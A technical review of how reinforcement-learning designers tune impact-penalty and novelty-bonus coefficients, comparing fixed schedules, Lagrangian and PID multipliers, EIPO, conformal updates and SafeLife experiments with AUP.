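The floor is a problem if the agent doesn't yet know its task. With a task value of 0, the useful action's net reward is 0.5b − 0.5, which is positive only for the first 15 uses. If the agent hasn't found the task reward by then, it stops acting. A better schedule would start the floor near 0 and raise it as the agent learned the task, while the part tied to novelty fell. The total might rise at some times and fall at others.

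### Lowering β instead

A designer can also schedule β, since lowering it shrinks the bonus even for vases the agent has never touched.

That makes a safer schedule for λ possible. In the same example, suppose the designer lowers β during training and sets

λ = 0.4 + β/4

Here λ depends on the largest bonus still available, not on the bonuses the agent has been receiving. The first smash has a net reward of −0.4 at every value of β. The useful action has a positive net reward for its first 99 uses if β stays at 4, and indefinitely once β is below 2.4. Lowering β from 4 to below 2.4 before the 100th use therefore avoids both paralysis and recklessness.

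This works because the agent in the example already knows both task values. Lowering β also reduces the bonus for useful states the agent hasn't found yet. If β reaches 0 before the agent discovers the task reward, the agent has no reason to keep looking.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for bonuses that fade to zero by themselves once the agent understands the local dynamics, because a persistent bonus can bias the final policy. This makes sense if only performance matters, but an agent that never touches a vase may never understand it, so the bonus for touching it may not fade.

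*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot with a temporary exploration reward and lasting penalties, though not impact penalties. The exploration reward disappeared after a few training iterations. The task reward came at the end of each episode, and walking incurred larger penalties than standing still, so the robot had an incentive to wait. The paper fixed this by adding a small penalty for waiting far from the target. Penalising inaction would be risky with an impact penalty, since the no-op is supposed to be the agent's safe option.

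### Bonus schedules in language models

The clearest comparison of schedules for β comes from work on language models. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability. The table gives the model's average score on four benchmarks and its score on MATH, the easiest of the four.

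| Schedule for the bonus | Average | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 87.3 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 85.1 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 | 85.4 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 | 86.7 |
| Staircase | 50.6 | 87.7 |

The constant bonus didn't improve the average. The staircase schedule, which kept the bonus strong and then cut it abruptly, did best. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model needs strong exploration early on, and that linear and cosine decay weaken it too soon. Their explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and come from one model, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact ranking.

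Two other comparisons favour some decay. *ICPO* (2025), which used a different bonus to train language models, found that every decaying schedule did better than a constant one. However, it recommends increasing the bonus gradually before reducing it, whereas the staircase starts at full strength. *AlphaSAGE* (2025) describes a system that searches for formulas to predict stock returns. Linear and exponential decay performed almost equally well, and constant weights did worse. The system also reduced the weight of another reward, so decaying the novelty bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

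None of these experiments had an impact penalty, and all of them measured task performance, not side effects.

Cutting the novelty bonus abruptly could work badly for an agent with an impact penalty. In the running example, λ = 2 allows the useful action while its bonus is large. If the designer removed the bonus in one step, the agent would freeze unless λ dropped in the same step.

Dai and colleagues also cap the bonus, which might reduce the need for a schedule. The bonus can't exceed a set fraction of the size of the task reward, so it can't turn a negative reward into a positive one. Suppose the cap in the running example were a third of an action's task value. The harmful action could then earn at most 1.6, so its break-even coefficient would be at most 0.4, while the useful action's would always be at least 1. Any fixed λ between 0.4 and 1 would work at every stage. But the cap is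 zero wherever the task reward is zero, so an agent with a sparse reward would lose its bonus where it needed one.

### Letting evolution choose

A researcher can search for a schedule instead of designing one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did this in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for agents that had to find keys and open doors in two small gridworlds. The agents received the task reward and three extra rewards: a count-based novelty bonus, a reward for being near the goal, and a reward for any action that changed their position, direction or what they carried. There was no impact penalty, and the last reward is nearly the opposite of one.

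Four evolutionary algorithms chose the weights of the extra rewards at five points in training, and the weights changed linearly between those points. A new agent trained from scratch on each candidate schedule, and the schedule's score was the task reward that agent earned after training. Each search ran for 15 generations of about 12 candidates. Ten agents with different random seeds then trained on the best schedule from each search.

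| Source of the schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| xNES | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DE | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| L-SHADE | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The last four rows show results for the evolutionary algorithms. In KeyCorridor, the schedules from DE and L-SHADE scored zero on seven of the ten seeds. Each search had used only one seed, so these schedules were probably overfitted to it.

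Novelty had the largest weight at the start of every evolved schedule, which fits the language-model results. In DoorKey, it also had the largest weight at the end of three of the four schedules. But a count-based bonus would have faded by then, so those agents may no longer have been strongly motivated by novelty.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba takes the failure of fixed equal weights as evidence that the schedule matters. I don't think the experiment shows this. The agents with only the task reward also had fixed weights, all zero, and they did well. The equal weights may have been too large, or the two extra rewards that never fade may have distracted the agents. A fixed novelty bonus on its own would have been a better comparison.

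The same kind of search could set λ, but only if the score included side effects. Otherwise, it would favour any schedule that let agents score higher by taking shortcuts. Designers would also have to measure those side effects, and each candidate agent would cause damage while training, so the method is limited to simulators.

### Separate policies for exploring and working

Schäfer and colleagues train two policies so that they don't have to choose when to end the bonus. The exploring policy receives the task reward and the bonus, and it collects all the experience. The working policy learns from that experience using only the task reward. They call this decoupled reinforcement learning. *Never Give Up* uses a similar idea in its β = 0 policy.

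They repeated their tests of β and fading speed on the decoupled agents to see whether these settings mattered less. For prediction-error bonuses, they set the fading speed by varying the predictor's learning rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. One test environment was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and must move right every time to reach the goal. There, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible score at almost every β from 0.01 to 100.

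The results were weaker in a corridor with its goal in the middle. The agent earns most by stopping at the goal, but the bonus draws it towards the unexplored far end. All the algorithms were sensitive to β there, although two of the decoupled ones were slightly less so.

Decoupling made training more robust but didn't reliably improve scores. With a count-based bonus and β = 1, the decoupled version of one standard algorithm averaged 0.70 in a medium-length corridor, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary version. In a 20-row DeepSea grid, the decoupled version averaged 0.42, compared with 0.74. Decoupling can lower scores partly because the policies diverge, so the working policy has to learn from situations it would rarely reach. Schäfer and colleagues reduced this divergence by adding a training term that discourages the policies from choosing different actions.

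None of their agents had an impact penalty, but decoupling would solve part of the timing problem. The working policy never receives a bonus, so its workable range of λ doesn't shift when the bonus fades. In the running example, that range stays at 0.3 to 1, so a fixed λ of 0.8 would work throughout.

The exploring policy, which acts in the world during training, still has the old problem. At λ = 0.8 it would smash three vases. A higher λ could stop it, but the working policy would then have no data on smashed vases and would have to extrapolate how bad they are. The designer can let the exploring policy break things in a simulator, but in a real kitchen decoupling only helps after training.

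### Clock or measurement?

Most of these schedules change a coefficient after a set number of steps, whether or not the agent has learned anything. The designer therefore has to guess how long learning will take. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the simplest SafeLife task and reused them on harder ones. On a version with more fragile patterns, they gave all agents another million steps, and the AUP agent still earned less than the unpenalised one. The λ schedule may have been too fast for that task, although the experiment didn't test this.

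Freitag and colleagues began adding the behaviour reward either after a fixed number of steps (250,000, 500,000 or 1 million) or when one of three measurements indicated that the agent had learned the task. Starting at 250,000 steps gave the worst results of the six options, though still better than using the full reward from the beginning. The other five performed about equally well. Adding the behaviour reward all at once worked nearly as well as phasing it in over as many as 200,000 steps. So the timing didn't need to be precise, as long as the agent had learned the task first.

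A rule that waits for a measured score can fail to trigger. Two of the three rules waited for a score to cross a fixed threshold, but in a task with a simulated fish the agents never crossed it, so they trained to the end without the behaviour reward. With an impact penalty, an agent skilled enough to break things but not to reach the threshold would never face the penalty. A deadline would prevent this by turning the penalty on regardless of the score. This might paralyse a slow learner, but that's usually better than letting it do permanent damage.

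The third rule triggered once the task reward levelled off at more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned. This rule needs no task-specific threshold, but it could misfire when rewards are sparse. A random policy then often earns 0, and 1.5 times 0 is 0, so a single lucky success could meet the 1.5-times half of the rule.

A coefficient can also track competence continuously. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) multiplies a learned "common sense" reward by the ratio of the task reward at that step to its maximum. This formula would be a poor choice for λ in a sparse-reward task, because the task reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent could break anything on the way without a penalty. Using the average task reward over recent episodes would avoid this.

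The humanoid-robot project *OmniH2O* (2024) uses an average of this kind to adjust a factor that scales rewards differently depending on their sign. Each adjustment multiplies the factor by 0.9999 if the average episode length is below 40, and by 1.0001 if it is above 120. Unlike a schedule based only on elapsed time, this can reverse if the robot gets worse. It's also slow, since doubling the factor takes about 6,900 adjustments.

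It is safer to set the part of λ that offsets novelty from β, which the designer knows exactly, than from the agent's average bonus, which reflects the places the agent usually goes and not the vase it has left alone. The floor should depend on the agent's competence, but task reward is an incomplete measure of competence. An agent that walks around the vase can earn the same score as one that walks through it, so the designer would have to measure side effects to know which one needs a higher λ.

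## Can feedback set the coefficients during training?

Feedback can adjust λ without the designer predicting when the bonus will fade, but it mostly reacts to harm that has already happened. The designer sets a limit on impact and measures how much the agent causes. A simple rule then raises λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent stays below.

### A budget for impact

Constrained reinforcement learning states the problem as

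maximise expected reward, subject to expected impact ≤ budget

where the reward can include a novelty bonus. To solve it, the learning algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty:

reward − λ × (impact − budget)

The policy trains to make this expression as large as possible, while λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, moves to make it as small as possible. If the agent is over budget, a higher λ makes the expression smaller, so λ rises. If the agent is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. After each batch of experience, the update is

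λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average impact − budget))

where η is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Lindner and colleagues note that a fixed λ also implies some constraint. But a designer may find it easier to specify how much damage is acceptable than to decide how many points of reward to deduct for it.

### A few updates by hand

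In the running example, the useful action has a task value of 1 and an impact of 1, and the harmful one has a task value of 1.2 and an impact of 4. Suppose the agent is exploring a building, and both actions earn a bonus of 4 while it keeps finding new rooms. The rooms start to run out in the sixth batch, and the bonus is gone after that. Each batch has ten episodes, and each episode offers one chance to take each action. The budget is 1 per episode, just enough for the useful action. λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1.

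| Batch | Bonus | λ | What the agent does | Average impact | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Both actions | 5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | Both actions | 5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | Both actions | 5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | Both actions | 5 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.6 | Useful action only | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.6 | Useful action only | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.6 | Nothing | 0 | −0.1 |
| 8 to 13 | 0 | 1.5 down to 1.0 | Nothing | 0 | −0.1 each |
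| 14 | 0 | 0.9 | Useful action only | 1 | 0 |

While the bonus is 4, the harmful action is worth taking until λ reaches 1.3, so the agent smashes 40 vases in the first four batches. By then λ is 1.6, which causes no problem until the bonus disappears. After that, the useful action is worth taking only if λ is below 1, so the agent does nothing for 70 episodes. λ falls more slowly than it rose because an idle agent is only 1 under budget, whereas a reckless one is 4 over.

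A faster multiplier does better here. With η = 0.4, the agent has one harmful batch and two idle ones. But with η = 1, λ jumps over the workable range. Once the bonus has gone, the agent takes both actions for one batch, does nothing for the next four, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Its impact averages exactly 1 over the cycle, so a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that the agent was meeting its budget.

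### Lag, overshoot and damping

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this problem the "dual-lag effect" because agents are unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots that are penalised for specific hazards, such as touching an obstacle. The robot experiments in this part had neither a novelty bonus nor a general impact penalty, so they show how multipliers behave but not how well they would work with a fading bonus.

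*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the lag using control theory. The standard update adds up past violations, a method engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps rising while the agent is over budget, even if its behaviour is improving, and falls only once the agent is under budget. As a result, the cost and λ can oscillate.

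Proofs that the standard method converges assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that if it does, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Making λ change faster reduced the oscillations in their experiments, but when it changed very fast, it swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

Their solution adds two terms:

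λ = max(0, K_I × accumulated excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The K's are constants. The middle term responds as soon as the agent goes over budget and disappears once the agent is back within it. The last term responds to a rising cost before the agent reaches its limit. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. In the building example, adding 0.3 times the previous batch's excess would reduce the harmful batches from four to three and the idle batches from seven to three.

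Belouadah and colleagues also add a penalty that applies only while the agent is over budget. The correction is stronger when the cost barely responds to changes in the policy and weaker when a small change could overshoot. Because the penalty doesn't accumulate, none of it remains once the agent is safe.

The controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates everything apart from λ that is moving the cost, such as changes in the policy, and compensates for it. It tightens the budget gradually, starting from the agent's initial cost. The table shows how often PPO agents broke the cost limit during training in two driving tasks.

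| Multiplier | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% |

The improvement is large, although results varied a lot between runs. Much of it seems to come from the gradual budget, since removing that in a separate RacecarGoal test raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. A more lenient budget leads to fewer violations because an abrupt one makes λ overshoot and oscillate. A fading novelty bonus would be one more disturbance for this controller to estimate, and it might handle that well. Still, agents that break the limit in over 40% of cases are far from safe.

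The choice of step sizes can bring the oscillations back. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, found that three widely used codebases set the multiplier's default step size 117 to 167 times as high as the policy's, whereas the convergence theory assumes the multiplier's is smaller. A fast multiplier is useful in practice because it shortens the time the agent spends over budget, but it also makes the policy and λ prone to oscillate together.

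Baelde identifies a second cause. The policy usually learns from a neural network's estimate of the cost, while λ responds to the measured cost. If the environment changes in a regular cycle and the estimated and measured costs respond differently, the mismatch can amplify the oscillations. In one set of tests, λ locked into such an oscillation in 29 of 50 runs with the standard update and 2 of 50 with PID, although the PID agents still lost most of the same reward. Using one estimate for both updates removes the mismatch, but any constant error in that estimate then becomes an error in the budget.

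This resonance probably wouldn't occur in the building example, because the bonus fades once rather than in a regular cycle. The advice about estimates could still matter for AUP. A designer might train the policy on AUP's learned penalty but update λ from a count of broken vases, and the penalty and the count could disagree for much of training.

All these controllers require choosing other settings instead of λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation warns that a large initial λ or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints and found them relatively stable only in a narrow range of settings. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared standard and PID updates on eight tasks and found neither consistently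 better. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the standard update ended at an average cost of 9 and PID at 27. In another, with a limit of 25, both met the limit and PID earned more reward. The PID settings were the same throughout, so better tuning might have changed some of these results.

### Adjusting the bonus instead

Feedback can also set the weight of the novelty bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Its constraint is that an agent trained with the bonus must earn as much task reward as the best agent trained without it. EIPO does not include an impact penalty.

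Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best agent would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy to estimate it. The task policy pursues only the task reward. The mixed policy pursues

(1 + α) × task reward + β × novelty

where α is the Lagrange multiplier. Dividing by 1 + α shows that the bonus coefficient is effectively β/(1 + α). If β is 4, raising α from 0 to 3 has the same effect as lowering β to 1.

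Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task policy learns from its experience how to earn more task reward.
2. The task policy acts, and the mixed policy learns from that experience how to improve its own total.

Each stage continues until it stops making progress. Learning from the other policy's experience works only if the two behave similarly, so the updates limit how far they can drift apart. At the end of the second stage, EIPO estimates the difference in task reward between the policies and updates α:

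α ← α − step size × (mixed policy's task reward − task policy's task reward)

If the mixed policy earns less reward, novelty is probably distracting it, so α rises and reduces the bonus's relative weight. If it earns more, exploration is helping, so α falls.

Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small maze with the task reward at the top and randomly placed objects in a corridor at the bottom. An ordinary agent trained with random network distillation kept getting novelty bonuses from the objects, which distracted it. With EIPO, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, before the agent had found the task reward, and rose after about a million.

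They then tested the methods on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus. Their main measure is the probability that one method outscores another, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. Against an agent with only the task reward, the fixed-weight bonus scored 0.49 and EIPO scored 0.65. So the fixed-weight bonus helped in some games and hurt in others, while EIPO gave a more consistent benefit.

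EIPO also scored 0.59 against a bonus that decayed on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, roughly matching a decay schedule, but in some it fell. In Carnival, the agent's score jumped late in training as α fell and the bonus regained weight, which a schedule that only decreases β would not have allowed.

On the games where exploration matters most, EIPO did about as well as the best fixed bonus. A version of Schäfer and colleagues' decoupled training did far worse on those games, with an average normalised score of 1.5 against EIPO's 436. Both methods keep two policies, so that alone can't explain EIPO's result, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the constraint. EIPO's gains were less consistent when it used a different novelty bonus, possibly because the starting value and step size of α need to suit the bonus.

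EIPO would not prevent side effects on its own, because smashing a vase satisfies the constraint if it doesn't reduce task reward. In the running example, the harmful action has the higher task value. A designer could subtract the impact penalty from the task reward before EIPO compares the policies, but this might bring back the early freeze. In a task like the penalised MysteryPath maze, where exploring lowers the score until the agent finds the goal, the mixed policy would score lower than a frozen task policy. α would then rise, shrinking the bonus when the agent most needed it.

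### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust λ at every step while an agent is in use, and prove a limit on its average loss. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses, such as 1 for breaking something and 0 otherwise. The update is

λ ← λ + η × (loss − target)

Their proofs use the opposite sign, but here, as in their robot experiment, a higher λ means more caution.

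With η = 0.1 and a target of 0.05, one loss raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and each safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore offset one loss, which matches the target rate of one loss in twenty steps.

The proof starts by adding up the updates over t steps, which gives

average loss = target + (current λ − starting λ) / (ηt)

The average can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps climbing. To rule that out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that a high enough λ makes the agent safe. More precisely, there must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. If λ starts no more than η above λ_safe, then after at least K steps

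average loss ≤ target + ((λ_safe − starting λ)/η + K) / t

Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 2 and K is 1. The agent can have at most 0.05t + 21 losses in t steps, which is 26 in the first 100 steps and 71 in the first 1,000. As long as the assumption about λ_safe remains true throughout, this bound holds even if an adversary chooses the events in the environment, and it requires no model of how the novelty bonus fades.

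A high enough λ on an impact penalty usually makes the agent choose the no-op, so the assumption is reasonable where doing nothing is safe, but it fails for a car on a motorway. It is also harder to justify for an agent that is still learning. The robot in Lekeufack and colleagues' experiment replans its route with the new λ at every step, but a neural network may need many updates before its behaviour changes, and the designer may not know how many. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) relies on the same assumption.

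The robot had to cross a crowded area in a recorded video of pedestrians, and it received no novelty bonus. Its λ multiplied a reward for keeping away from people rather than a general impact penalty.

| Setting | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for avoiding people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m |
| Adjusted λ, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Adjusted λ, η = 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m |
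| Adjusted λ, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m |
| Fixed cautious setting | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m |

The first and last rows show recklessness and paralysis. Feedback avoided both, but only when λ changed quickly enough. The test used a single scene, so the values of η are unlikely to carry over to other scenes. Lekeufack and colleagues also don't guarantee that the agent will do useful work, since one that never moved could satisfy their limit on losses.

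### When harm can't be undone

Because feedback responds to damage that has already happened, λ in the building example rises only after the agent has smashed vases. Common software has the same weakness. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* starts λ at 0.001, so the agent faces almost no penalty at first.

Starting with a high λ is safer. If λ begins at 2 in the building example, with η still 0.1, the agent does useful work while the bonus lasts and never smashes a vase. It then does nothing for 110 episodes while λ falls to 0.9. This idle period is probably acceptable if it prevents irreversible damage. The agent never smashes a vase because the bonus is tied to the rooms and fades for both actions together. With a separate count-based bonus for each action, smashing a vase would keep its full bonus until the agent first smashed one, which it would do as λ fell towards 1.

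Another option is to predict harm. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and its sensors measured its distance from them. The agent took no unsafe actions with the paper's method, but it took some while learning with three standard methods, two of them based on Lagrange multipliers. Distance is an obvious warning sign for a known hazard, but designers may have no such sign for a side effect they haven't thought of.

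The worst cases can also get worse while the average improves. *Saute RL* (2022) measured safety costs in a simulated driving task without an impact penalty. An agent with no constraint had an average cost of 19.9 per episode. With the PID multiplier, the average fell to 13.7, but the 99th percentile, which only the worst 1% of episodes exceed, rose from 68 to 83. The paper's own method, which aims to meet the constraint in practically every episode, had an average of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 0.

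Setting the budget too high can encourage harm. If the designer in the building example sets it at 2 instead of 1, the useful action uses only half of it. λ then keeps falling until the harmful action becomes worthwhile again, and in the long run the agent smashes a vase in about one episode in four. Conformal updates have the same flaw. With a target of 0.05, λ falls during safe periods, and an agent that gains from harm will eventually cause a loss about once every twenty steps.

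Setting the conformal target to 0 prevents this drift, because λ then never falls. If a high enough λ stops all losses, the agent in the earlier example can incur at most 21 losses over its lifetime. A larger η lowers this limit. But if λ ends up too high for useful work after the bonus fades, the agent stays paralysed until someone intervenes.

The designer therefore still has to choose the budget carefully, which requires some idea of how much impact the job needs. If the budget in the building example were 0.5, the agent would eventually be idle half the time. The choice can also greatly affect reward. In Spoor and colleagues' navigation task where PID exceeded the limit of 10, raising the limit to 25 increased the reward earned by agents with the standard multiplier from 6.6 to 22.8.

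An average budget makes most sense when individual failures do little harm. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a factory robot that was allowed to fail on 5% of its attempts to pick up items from a conveyor belt. Their method kept the failure rate at that level, which is acceptable when a failure only means a dropped item. If one failure could burn down the factory, a hard limit on what the robot may do would be better than a target rate.

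## Do results from side-effect gridworlds carry over to larger agents?

The trade-off between side effects and paralysis carries over to larger agents, as does at least one method for managing it, but the penalty coefficients don't. In SafeLife, a game with billions of states, agents with an impact penalty go from causing damage to doing nothing as the penalty coefficient λ rises. AUP reduces side effects there, as it did in small gridworlds, but with the λ that suited the gridworlds, SafeLife agents would have lost most of their reward.

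The trade-off, a method and a tuned value of λ each need different evidence to show that they carry over. If a large λ paralyses agents in two environments, the trade-off has recurred, but the designer may still have no good way to manage it. If a method reduces side effects in both environments after retuning, the method has carried over. A tuned λ has carried over only if it works in the new environment without retuning.

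The SafeLife experiments test how an impact penalty behaves in a larger world, but none of them had a novelty bonus, so they don't test what happens there when the bonus fades.

### From dozens of states to billions

The gridworlds in *Conservative Agency* are deterministic and have dozens of states each. Each contains one side effect, which happens as soon as the agent takes the wrong step. The agent can visit every state many times and store a separate value for each. Turner and colleagues point out that SafeLife differs in all these ways. A program generates its levels at random, each level offers many chances to cause side effects, and a small disturbance can take a long time to unfold. The agent sees only a tiny fraction of the possible states, so it needs a neural network to estimate their values.

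A SafeLife level is a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. The agent can move, create or destroy a cell next to it, or do nothing. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. It loses the points it earned for cells if its work is undone. Green patterns don't affect the task reward but are easy to disrupt, and disrupting them is a side effect, like breaking the vase. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

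Side effects are hard to measure because the level changes by itself. Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for another 1,000 steps after the agent's episode ends, and do the same with a copy in which the agent never acted. They record how often each kind of cell occupies each square, then calculate how much they would have to move, add or remove to turn one record into the other. Shifting a pattern slightly therefore counts as a smaller side effect than destroying it. They divide the result by the largest possible value for the level. A score of 0 means no side effects.

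The agents don't train on this measure, because the test checks whether they avoid harms that nobody has listed. Wainwright and Eckersley's cruder training penalty subtracts λ for every cell that comes to differ from its starting state, and restores it if the cell changes back. Goal cells are exempt. Adding a cell to a goal area is worthwhile if it disturbs fewer than three other cells at λ = 1, or fewer than 1.5 at λ = 2.

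### SafeLife's 2019 results

Wainwright and Eckersley tested each agent on 100 levels, playing each level 10 times. The table shows results for levels without spawners. Performance is the share of the maximum score. The coefficient λ rose gradually during training, so the table gives its final value.

| Final λ | Creation: performance | Creation: side effects | Removal: performance | Removal: side effects |
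|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In pattern creation, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 2 cut performance by 44% and side effects by 63%. Because side effects fell more than performance, the penalty made the agents more careful as well as less active. Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good compromise, although side effects were still far from zero. At λ = 1.5 and above, the agents usually reached the 1,000-step limit without finishing the level.

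The penalty worked much worse in levels with spawners. These are the results for pattern removal:

| Final λ | Performance | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With the penalty at λ = 0.5, the agent did modestly better on green patterns but started destroying yellow cells, because every new one counted as a change from the starting state. This is interference, like the household robot taking away the resident's dinner. Disruption of yellow patterns rose from about 0.1 without the penalty, which is roughly what chance alone produces, to 0.91 with it, and the average level took 988 steps instead of 131.

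The penalty itself led this agent to do damage, so the usual account of recklessness, in which the task reward outweighs the penalty, doesn't fit. Raising λ increases the incentive to destroy yellow cells, at least until the agent gives up on nearly everything, as it did at λ = 1.5.

Results were even worse on the navigation task. The agent only has to reach the exit, and it can cross either a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon grow back.

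| Final λ | Levels completed | Side effects on green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

A penalty coefficient of 0.1, a fifth of the lowest used in the other tasks, nearly stopped the agents from finishing and made them no safer. They still did plenty of damage, so they weren't literally frozen.

Part of the explanation is probably that leaving one level during training starts another, where the moving patterns soon depart from their starting state whatever the agent does. Wainwright and Eckersley say that the resulting penalties discourage agents from starting new levels. At λ = 0.1, ten changed cells cancel the single point for reaching the exit. The agents also had no memory and often got caught in loops around obstacles, so navigation was difficult even without a penalty.

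### A task with no middle setting

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a later report hosted by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, tests more values of λ in SafeLife. In pattern removal with spawners, changing λ made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell close to zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, so at values of λ in between, both were poor.

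That penalty had no workable range on this task. The sweep found no value of λ that was both safe and useful, so lowering λ in smaller steps wouldn't have helped. The designer would have needed a different penalty or a different training method.

Pattern creation with spawners had a more gradual trade-off. Agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. The report combines the two in a single score:

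score = 75 × performance + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, which is higher than any trained agent scored in the creation sweep. This result depends on the weight of 200, but it also appears outside that sweep. The same formula gives scores between about −21 and −5 for Wainwright and Eckersley's averages for pattern creation without spawners, with the best at λ = 1.

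In navigation, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, which they had not done in 2019, but the damage was still substantial. No agent reliably learned to cross the robust yellow region instead of the fragile green one. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

Even within SafeLife, the value of λ at which agents gave up varied between sweeps. In the later sweep, performance on pattern removal with spawners collapsed above about λ = 0.35, but in the 2019 sweep it was still 0.70 at λ = 0.5. The sweeps may have used different versions of the game or the penalty. A designer who copied λ from one to the other would have got different results on a task with the same name.

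### AUP with one arbitrary goal

The AUP gridworld agents had 30 random auxiliary goals by default. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used one. They trained a network to compress each view of the game into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the view, and they used that number as the auxiliary reward. The number had no particular meaning and didn't indicate which cells were supposed to be fragile.

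An arbitrary goal can still be useful because of how AUP treats reversible changes. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another in at most k steps, and back again in at most k steps. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the best attainable values in the two states differ by no more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the difference in value is at most 1 if the agent can get back in one step, and at most about 2.9 if it needs three. If the agent can't get back at all, the difference can be as large as 33. Pushing a crate that the agent can easily push back therefore carries a small penalty, while wedging it in a corner can carry a large one. This argument doesn't depend on the number of states, which is a reason to expect the method to work in larger environments. But the proof concerns exact values, and the SafeLife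 agents had only learned estimates.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four tasks using the settings they had tuned on simple pattern creation, usually with eight random levels in each training set. The table compares AUP with an agent with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern creation | 28% | Higher |
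| Simple pattern removal | About 75% | Similar |
| Creation among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creation with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, so the method carried over fairly strongly. The size of the benefit varied a lot, however, and AUP wasn't always the safest option. Penalizing cells that differed from the starting state led to fewer side effects in pattern removal and in pattern creation with more green patterns present, but it also earned less reward. That penalty has an advantage in levels without spawners because the agent causes every change to a green pattern there.

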